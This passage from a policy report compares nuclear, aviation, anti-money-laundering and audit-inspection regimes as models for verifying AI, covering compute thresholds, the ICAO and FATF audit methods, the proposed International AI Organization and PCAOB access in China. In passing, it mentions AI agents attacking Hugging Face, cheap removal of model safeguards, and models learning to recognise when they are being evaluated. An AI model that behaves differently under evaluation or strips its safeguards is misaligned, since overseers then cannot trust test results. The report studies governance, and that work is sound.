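Inspectors could also count large training runs, which developers measure by the number of arithmetic operations. Proposed treaties would start regulating models at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how the amount of computing relates to danger. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres that cooperate, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would provide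 better evidence, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

The plutonium problem would return here in a new form. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and that inspectors cannot account for 1% of the year's work. The missing work is

1,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

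The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and subjects it to extra scrutiny. If one data centre's records omitted 1% of its computation, the omission could therefore conceal the training of such a model.

### What it could not count

Model weights are the biggest gap in applying nuclear-style inspections to AI. A stocktake can reveal that plutonium is missing, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. Anyone can download published weights, and Gomes notes that people now run smaller models on ordinary computers that no inspector monitors. Removing a model's safeguards can take as few as ten training examples and cost less than 20 cents.

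Harmful use is just as hard to count, because a chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether a student or a hacker is using it. An inspector who counted OpenAI's chips in July 2026 would probably have found them all in place while the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Hardware inspections cannot detect bias. The Latin American child-welfare model was far below any threshold in these proposals, and counting chips would not have shown which children it missed.

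### Three objections and Belfield's replies

Critics of the plan say that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main powers accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. The first point is reasonable, but the second overstates what tests can show. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, and models have since become better at recognising when they are being evaluated. Tests can still show that a model is dangerous, which may be enough to persuade governments to negotiate.

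A second objection is that AI is intangible software, whereas uranium is a physical material. Belfield answers that software is only the end product. By 2030, training a frontier model could require tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. This argument is strong for training but weak for everything that happens afterwards. Belfield acknowledges that it may also weaken if developers learn to train models with fewer chips or to spread the work over many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, though these were much smaller than frontier models.

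Some critics also say that the IAEA has failed. Belfield counters that, by most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting breaches. Iran's case supports both sides. The agency has done an auditor's job by stating clearly and publicly what it can't see, but neither its Board nor the Security Council has managed to restore access.

Belfield's paper also describes the IAEA as monitoring the safety and security of power stations to ensure that companies and governments comply, which overstates its powers. An AI agency with binding authority over safety would go well beyond the nuclear precedent, so the IAEA's record doesn't show that governments would accept one.

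### What the comparison is still good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of the analyses stress its limitations. Besides the objections above, they mention that AI is developing quickly and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Several recommend borrowing different functions from different institutions.

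Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison. Even if AI does not closely resemble uranium, the comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and verification, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings about what fails.

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The agency Belfield proposes would depend on a supply of chips that the United States and its allies control, and he thinks it would more likely begin without China. China could reasonably see the agency as another attempt to preserve America's lead.

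The distribution of computing power makes this problem worse. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. In the nuclear system, these two countries are among the five that choose which sites to open to inspectors. If they kept the same privilege for AI, inspectors would have their strongest rights in countries that together have only about a tenth of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

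## Aviation and money-laundering reviews, and a plan to copy them for AI

An international auditor could examine national regulators and leave them to oversee companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, does this for air safety. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, does it for laws against money laundering and the funding of terrorism. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed copying both for AI. This approach would keep foreign inspectors away from company secrets, but a regulator can pass its audit and still approve a dangerous product.

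### How ICAO audits a government

An ICAO audit of Kenya would examine whether the country's aviation authority can find out how well Kenyan airlines maintain their engines, and whether it acts on what it finds. ICAO emphasises that it does not directly audit airlines or other aviation businesses. Its audit programme began in 1999 and had covered 187 states by January 2025.

The auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. The averages below come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

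| Critical element | What the state needs | World average, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | A law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Training and minimum qualifications for technical staff | 63.2% |
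| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on pilots, airlines and others before they start work | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of licence holders afterwards | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A way to make licence holders fix problems, with penalties if necessary | 57.1% |

Governments are evidently better at passing laws than at making anyone fix a fault.

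The auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions" (790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024). Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight subject areas, such as pilot licensing or accident investigation. The state has to supply the evidence. If the auditors don't get enough, they mark the answer "not satisfactory" and issue a finding, which stays open until ICAO confirms that the state has fixed the problem.

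The state's overall score is called effective implementation:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100.

For example, suppose a country builds no aircraft, so 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to it. If its answers to 490 of the other 700 are satisfactory, it scores 70%.

Every question counts equally, which can make a weak regulator look strong. Suppose 450 of those 700 questions concern laws, staffing and manuals, and the country passes all of them. The other 250 concern licensing, inspections and enforcement, and it passes 100. It would score 550 out of 700, or 79%, well above the world average, despite passing only 40% of the questions about what it does in practice. ICAO therefore also calculates a separate score for the last three elements, and another for the questions that matter most to safety.

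The world average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% at the end of 2024, although an ICAO paper for its 2025 assembly gives 67.7% for the same date. In July 2026 ICAO put the average for 2025 at 69%. Individual states' scores changed much more. In repeat audits over the decade, scores rose 50 times, by an average of 21 points, and fell 39 times, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that its audits help. The falls are large enough to suggest that oversight can worsen quickly, or that some audit teams are stricter than others.

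### Old scores and urgent warnings

ICAO carried out 15 audits in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. At that rate, auditing every member once would take about 13 years. ICAO also postponed ten visits and other checks at states' request between 2022 and 2024. Serkan Simitcioglu, who runs the programme, said in ICAO's *Insight* (2026) that there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results, though ICAO had not decided on any.

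Between audits, ICAO can demand documents, and a state that fails to answer risks a finding. ICAO also sends validation missions to check whether a state has fixed earlier problems. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the country scored 70.12% in its 2023 audit and 91.45% after such a mission in April 2026. That is an achievement, but a mission that mainly rechecks old findings is less likely to reveal new problems elsewhere.

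In the worst cases, ICAO issues a "significant safety concern", which means that a state is letting an airline or other licence holder operate below minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. ICAO shares the technical details with all its members. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns were unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025).

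Russia's case shows how a technical finding can become a political dispute. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russian airlines kept hundreds of leased foreign aircraft, and Russia entered them in its own register. ICAO said that nobody had supplied evidence that the aircraft had been removed from their previous registers, and that the aircraft were still flying without valid certificates of airworthiness. On 15 June 2022, ICAO told Russia and the other members of its concern, which would become public if Russia did not resolve it within 90 days.

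The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) calls the decision political. Russia objects that ICAO made no visit, and that the public warning covers the whole field of airworthiness although thousands of Russian aircraft have only one registration. The second objection has some merit, since readers of the website would not learn which aircraft were at issue. But double registration breaches the aviation treaty whatever anyone's motives were, because an aircraft may not have two nationalities at once. Russia also relies on a score of 80.69% from an audit about ten years earlier, in 2014 and 2015, which is a good argument for letting scores expire.

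Anyone can look up a state's safety scores on ICAO's website and compare them with the world average. ICAO audits security (protection against bombs, hijackers and sabotage) separately and is more secretive about the results. At the end of 2024, 11 states had a total of 24 unresolved security concerns, which ICAO posted on a restricted portal. An international AI auditor could likewise publish a warning about a regulator that ignores dangerous models, but tell only governments about a regulator that leaves model weights badly guarded.

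### Other countries impose the penalties

ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an airline. The states that control large aviation markets impose the penalties, and they use ICAO's standards to justify them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) sorts countries whose airlines serve the United States into two categories. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 2 if FAA inspectors found its oversight below ICAO standards. In April 2025 the category included Bangladesh and the joint authority of six Eastern Caribbean states. The FAA downgraded Costa Rica to Category 2 in 2019, after 23 years in Category 1. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* explains that Costa Rican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but not start new ones.

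The European Union goes further and bans airlines outright. Aviation24.be counted 117 airlines on the EU's list in April 2022. Of these, 90 came from 15 states whose authorities the EU considered too weak, so a well-run airline could lose its European routes because of its government's failings. Another 21 were Russian. By June 2025 the total had risen to 170.

This gives airlines a strong reason to press their own governments for better inspectors. The audits have probably helped make flying safer, but nobody can say by how much. Fatal accidents have fallen steeply since the audits began. ICAO compares this fall with a projection based on earlier accident rates, but acknowledges that better technology and other measures also contributed. Nearly every state has been audited, so there is no obvious group of unaudited states for comparison.

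### What an audit of a regulator missed in the Boeing 737 MAX

The United States had one of the world's most respected aviation regulators when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. The country had scored about 91% in a 2007 ICAO audit.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis listed 0.6 degrees as the most the software could move the tail, while the limit on the finished aircraft was 2.5 degrees. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, the manuals and training for airline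 pilots left the software out.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, as American law allowed. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. After the crashes, the FAA convened a review team with experts from NASA and nine foreign regulators, including China's. The team concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing certification work.

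An ICAO auditor could have confirmed that the United States had a certification procedure, trained engineers and the power to ground aircraft. But the FAA mishandled one system on one aircraft, and an auditor would have found this only by choosing that system's file and understanding the engineering in it.

Most other regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's approval, so they shared its mistake, much as buyers around the world had relied on the German evaluation of Infineon's chips. After the second crash they stopped relying on the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and dozens of countries followed before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The European regulator reviewed the aircraft itself before letting it fly again in January 2021. But no major market downgraded the United States or banned its airlines in general.

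AI regulators may depend on companies even more than the FAA did. Trager and colleagues note that a few private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write AI standards. Auditors of such a regulator should therefore pick several approved models and follow each decision from the developer's evidence to the final signature. The review team did this for the 737 MAX, but only after the crashes.

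### How the Financial Action Task Force judges countries

The FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies that work in the same way. Its reviews are called mutual evaluations because the assessors are officials from other member countries. A team usually includes specialists in law, financial supervision and law enforcement. They study the country's laws, spend two or three weeks there interviewing officials and bankers, and write a report. The members then debate the report and publish it.

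The assessors give two sets of marks. The first is for laws and institutions, which they compare with the FATF's 40 recommendations, one of which is that banks should identify their customers. These marks range from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The second is for effectiveness, which they measure against 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. These marks range from "high" to "low".

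The FATF added the second set of ratings, for effectiveness, in 2013, and the two sets often differ. In a 2022 report, it found that 52% of countries had adequate laws and structures for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were achieving the intended results. ICAO's main score would combine these two measures into one percentage. An AI regime would do better to rate them separately, as the FATF does, because a country could pass an excellent AI law and never use it.

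A country with poor marks usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF may put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The country agrees to an action plan, reports regularly, and leaves the list after a visit confirms that it has carried out the plan. The "black list" is for the worst cases, and in October 2025 it held North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF calls on all countries to apply extra checks to business with black-listed states and, in the most serious cases, to take countermeasures.

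It attaches no such penalty to the grey list, but banks and investors may respond to a listing by asking for more paperwork, charging more or leaving.

### What grey-listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They found that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. These figures do not add up to the total because Kida and Paetzold estimated each one separately.

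Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries tend to have other problems that also deter investors, so simply comparing them with the rest would be misleading. They therefore used a machine-learning method called lasso, which starts with many variables that might matter, such as growth or interest rates, and discards those that add little to the prediction. After allowing for the remaining variables, they estimated how much of the fall in capital coincided with listing.

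The method can adjust only for measured factors. If a banking scandal both frightened investors and led to the listing, the 7.6% might include some of the scandal's effect. The figure is also an average, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to any one country.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, found a smaller effect using records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. Listed countries received up to 7 to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The study counted payments and did not measure their value, so it doesn't contradict the IMF estimate. Both results suggest that a list with no formal penalty can still hurt the countries on it, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to discipline states without a treaty.

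### Box-ticking, charities and poorer states

It is much less clear whether the pressure reduces crime. Trager and colleagues cite a rise in the share of countries complying with the 40 recommendations, from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, while banks and other firms spend over a hundred times more on compliance than the authorities recover. These figures are rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, and they leave out any crimes that the rules deter. Even so, the system would look expensive unless they were wrong by a very large factor.

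Banks have a reason to apply money-laundering rules mechanically, because a regulator can punish them for missing a suspicious customer but rarely for turning away an honest one. Closing the account is often the safest course. Charities that work in war zones are especially likely to suffer. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had banking problems, such as delayed transfers.

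Governments can also use the standards as a pretext. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that let the interior minister suspend charity staff under investigation for terrorism offences, and presented it as a response to the FATF. The FATF still grey-listed Turkey in October 2021, and urged it to supervise charities according to the risk they posed.

The FATF acknowledged these harms in a 2021 review of unintended consequences. In 2023 it revised its recommendation on non-profits to require focused and proportionate measures, and in 2025 it changed its standards to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers. Under listing rules changed in October 2024, reviews concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. The least developed countries face review only if they pose a significant risk, and they get up to two years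 to improve first. The FATF expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries under review.

These changes are sensible, but some took more than 30 years to make. An AI regime could adopt two of them from the start, by setting lighter duties for countries with little advanced AI and by checking for harm from excessive caution. Without that check, a regulator that wanted a good mark might ban useful medical software because it had no staff to assess it.

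### The plan for an International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) for civilian AI. The IAIO would agree minimum standards with national regulators and then certify states. To be certified, a state would need laws that match the standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have to comply with the resulting rules.

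They sketch three kinds of licence that a certified state might have to require. The first covers the development and release of any model trained with more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The second covers companies that train large models. The third covers data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms.

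Member states would impose the penalties. Each would pass a law banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. A software company in an uncertified country could not sell its chatbot to members, and a manufacturer elsewhere might have to stop using that chatbot to design its products. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified states, though governments could still deny chips to certified states for other reasons.

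The IAIO could make these trade laws a condition of certification. Punishment would then be automatic, and members would have to organise to prevent it. Under most treaties, members have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer that another did it. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that it might unravel if one of the largest markets left.

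States that cannot afford an expert regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. The IAIO's staff would do the technical work, but the state would still impose any fines or bans. A country with two AI start-ups could earn a certificate without building its own agency.

### Why inspectors would stay out of the laboratories

A foreign inspector who learns how a leading company trains its models could take that knowledge home, and hackers could steal it from an international body's files. Under the plan, an American agency would examine American developers and a Chinese agency would examine Chinese ones, so the most valuable secrets would stay in their home country. Trager and colleagues call the national agency a "firewall".

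Some secrets might still leak through the standards. Suppose a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. The IAIO would need to lower its threshold, but explaining why would tell every member that the method exists. A state could recommend a new threshold without giving reasons, or brief a few trusted officials in confidence, as governments do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. Trager and colleagues expect that governments will sometimes refuse to share anyway.

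The larger drawback is that other countries would have to trust the national regulator. Even an experienced regulator can know too little about a product it has approved, as the 737 MAX showed. Foreign governments would also have much less chance of catching a regulator that was protecting a national champion. The IAIO could reduce this risk by examining a random sample of the regulator's files at the regulator's office, with trade secrets blacked out, though the redactions might remove information the IAIO needed.

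The arrangement would also be unequal, as would a copy of the nuclear system. International staff would monitor companies in states that could not afford their own regulator, while the United States and China would not let those staff in.

### Could members exclude the United States or China?

Aviation penalties work because the countries that impose them have something the others need. Costa Rica needs American airports far more than the United States needs Costa Rican airlines. In AI, the United States and China have most of the computing power and many of the best models, so a member that shut either of them out would seriously damage its own companies.

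The existing bodies' record is not encouraging. No G7 country has ever been on either FATF list. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest effectiveness mark for preventing the misuse of companies, but its other marks were high enough to keep it off the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by late 2025 it had not listed the country, despite Ukraine's requests.

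Trager and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that the most powerful states broadly agree about preventing air crashes and the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI diverge. They suggest that a smaller group of countries could start and add members later. Such a group would have some influence, because a developer that wanted to sell across Europe and Japan, for example, might press its own government to seek a certificate.

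Chips would give members less leverage over the two leading powers. The United States has little to fear from a ban because American companies design most advanced chips, although Taiwan makes many of them and a Dutch company supplies essential machinery. China already faces American export controls, so an IAIO ban would do it little further harm, and it would gain little from a certificate that did not guarantee access to chips.

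A narrower penalty might be more credible. When regulators lost confidence in the FAA's judgement about one aircraft, they grounded that aircraft without penalising the rest of American aviation. IAIO members could suspend one model until its home regulator had answered their questions. They would need to know something about the model to do this, so the IAIO would have to do more than certify states. The United States has credibly threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if their auditors refused inspection, but few other governments could make such a threat against a powerful country.

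Members would also have to enforce the import ban, which is difficult when the banned input is software. An aircraft has a registration number painted on it, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a banned model to design a pump. Published model weights would be even harder to keep out. Members could feasibly ban the sale of access to a model, but a ban on everything made with it would depend mainly on companies' own declarations.

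### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues think World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would permit the bans. The rules let governments restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A WTO panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. A ban based on an agreed international standard would be more likely to pass this test than one based on a single country's rule.

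A WTO dispute over shrimp suggests where the plan is vulnerable. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it, partly because it excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even if they were caught by turtle-safe methods. The United States then made its rules more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld them.

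The IAIO's import ban would have the same defect, because it would exclude even a thoroughly tested model if the developer's government had no certificate. Members could probably fix this by letting such a developer qualify through an independent audit. They would also have to accept regulations that differ from their own but work equally well. With those changes, the plan would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. A government that disliked the ruling could still delay it indefinitely by appealing, since the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

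### Could the standards keep up?

ICAO published a new edition of its list of questions at the end of 2024 but gave states more than six months to prepare for it, so the 2020 edition was still in use in early 2025. National laws change more slowly. ICAO found that a third of its members struggle to set up procedures for updating their aviation laws and regulations on time. Aviation can tolerate such delays better than AI can because aircraft designs last for decades.

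The proposed licensing threshold shows the difficulty. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held for three years, the requirement would halve four and a half times:

10^24 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^22 operations.

A data centre with 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would need about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations. Three years later, a developer could use it to train an equally capable model in about 31 hours without needing a licence. The threshold would still cover the largest new models, but it would gradually stop covering models with the abilities that had worried people when they set it.

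Trager and colleagues argue that a private body, or a partnership between governments and companies, could revise standards faster than a UN agency. That is plausible, but each revision would still have to pass into national law. Adoption would be faster if the law set only lasting duties, such as a duty to license dangerous models and to give inspectors access, and let regulators change thresholds and tests by order. The IAIO could then certify that a regulator can make such changes within weeks. It could also run yearly audits of the few states with frontier developers, since it would not need to treat all its members alike.

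### Would it cover algorithmic bias?

Trager and colleagues say that their regime could address harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety. They add, rightly, that standards for testing bias mostly wouldn't reveal dangerous secrets, because an auditor can compare error rates between groups without learning how to build a frontier model.

The first claim is weaker. The Latin American child-welfare model is far too small to need any of the three licences. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the number of operations has little to do with how unfairly a system treats people. The trade penalties would not affect it either, because a ministry that uses its own software on its own citizens exports nothing that another country could refuse to buy.

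The plan also depends on international agreement about minimum standards, but governments disagree about which groups to protect and which errors matter most. The IAIO could still ask whether a state's law requires public agencies to measure errors for each protected group, and whether an independent regulator checks the results. It could readily adapt ICAO's questions about surveillance and enforcement for this purpose. Such an audit might have revealed that nobody was checking the child-welfare system, but the IAIO would need separate standards for it and a penalty other than a trade ban.

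## American inspections of audit firms in China

In 2022 China let American inspectors read the files of audit firms on its territory, after refusing for more than a decade. It gave way because Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The case shows clearly that a country can use access to its market to obtain inspections abroad. The inspections also offer a model for checking the private firms that audit AI developers.

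### An inspector of auditors

A company whose shares trade in the United States must hire an accounting firm to audit its accounts every year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those firms. Congress created the board in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work in 2000 and $27 million for consulting and other services, so Andersen could have lost both kinds of work by giving an honest but unwelcome opinion.

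PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditors checked. They judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion, but do not repeat the audit. The board can fine a firm or withdraw the registration it needs to audit companies listed in America. If inspectors find weaknesses in a firm's quality controls, the firm has a year to fix them before the board makes them public. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the board revoked the registrations of 97 firms in November 2026, the largest such action in its history.

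There is some evidence that inspections improve audits. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those whose governments blocked inspections. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

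### Why China refused

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Other governments also had legal objections to foreign inspectors, but more than 20 of them resolved these by agreement, according to Flook, in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. Chinese officials insisted on reviewing the working papers before any American saw them. By 2022 only mainland China and Hong Kong still refused inspections, and Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* reports that they cited national security and confidentiality.

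The first reason was more plausible for state-owned companies, since an oil company's audit papers might describe reserves or government contracts. China also treated inspections as a matter of sovereignty. Its securities law, as revised in 2019, bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and requires official permission to send documents about securities business out of the country. But inspectors cannot know what the host country has removed if they see only documents it has already reviewed.

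### Luckin Coffee and the law of 2020

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq exchange, invented more than $300 million of sales between April 2019 and January 2020. Employees built a fake operations database and altered bank records, according to Caixin's *Luckin Coffee to Pay $180 Million to Settle U.S. Securities Fraud Case* (2020). Luckin agreed to pay a $180 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. But the Chinese government had to approve the payment, according to Ho's *SEC Fines Chinese Chain Luckin $180 Million for Accounting Fraud*.

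The fraud at Luckin drew attention to how little American regulators could check, though it is an awkward argument for inspecting Chinese auditors, because an external audit caught it. Senators had introduced a bill on such inspections in 2019, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2020, seven weeks after Luckin disclosed the fraud.

Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, the PCAOB must decide whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting audit firms completely. If so, the SEC identifies the companies that use those firms, and after three such years in a row it must ban trading in their shares. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022. The penalty would be automatic, like the import bans in the plan for an International AI Organization, and would fall on companies with good reason to press Beijing for a compromise. Mayer Brown's *PCAOB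 and China sign agreement on audit firm inspections and investigations* (2022) estimated that securities worth about $1.5 trillion were at risk.

### Eight audits in Hong Kong

China signed an agreement in August 2022, 20 months after the act became law. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three terms:

1. The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
2. Its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep what they need.
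3. They can question anyone who worked on the audits.

Neither side published the agreement itself, as the law firm Davis Polk noted, and the two governments' summaries differed in emphasis. The American summary promised "direct access" to staff. The Chinese summary said that documents would pass through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews.

The board tested the terms at once. According to PCAOB (2022), more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They first picked five audits, concentrating on the kinds that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. They then added two in which the inspected firm had done part of the work for another auditor, and an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. The right to add files during a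 visit is valuable because it is not enough for a firm to tidy up only the files on the original list. In December 2022 the board declared that it had complete access.

The PCAOB published the results in May 2023. In all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work, though the companies' accounts were not necessarily false. The PCAOB called these rates unacceptable but similar to those in first inspections in other countries. About 40% of the audits it inspected worldwide in 2022 had such shortcomings.

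The eight audits are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general. The board deliberately looked for risky audits, and even in a random sample, seven failures out of eight would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. According to CFO Dive, the board also withheld the names of the eight companies, so investors could not tell which accounts to trust less.

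### The agreement and the board by 2026

The access has led to penalties. In November 2023 the board fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. In July 2025 it permanently barred Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, over audit work for Luckin and two other companies. It also fined the firm $75,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025), so the loss of future business was probably the heavier punishment.

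American officials still doubt China's good faith. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited China for the first time and watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the visit as part of an effort to preserve the agreement.

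Meanwhile, the board has lost support in Washington. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its duties to the SEC, but the Senate's rules on budget bills blocked the proposal. The SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its standards and its budget, which was $399.7 million in 2025. The board cut its budget by 9.4% for 2026 and halved its chair's salary, according to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025). For 2027 it has asked for $350 million. It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). Logothetis, the board's chair, warned in June that without change "we could find ourselves becoming obsolete" (Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026)).

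*PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board's new plan directs enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That may be a sensible use of a smaller budget, but it would be a poor rule for AI, because inspectors would not act on a careless safety audit until the model had hurt someone.

### Who checks the AI auditors?

American developers have agreed in an accord with the White House to hire outside auditors. A developer that hires and pays its own auditor can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

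A developer can gain from choice even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a flaw that any competent auditor has an 80% chance of reporting. The developer sounds out four auditors and hires one that sees no problem. The flaw will then reach the final report only if all four notice it, and if they judge independently, the chance of that is

0.8^4 ≈ 41%.

Shopping around has roughly halved the chance of a bad report, although nobody has lied.

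An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to separate the effect of the payment from that of the rechecking.

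Brundage and colleagues want both kinds of protection for AI. They say alternatives to payment by the developer need urgent study. In the meantime, auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, would oversee them. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would give final approval to its standards.

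The PCAOB gets most of its money from fees on listed companies and brokers, so the audit firms it inspects do not pay for it. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that the PCAOB polices but has never removed.

### Objections to an AI version

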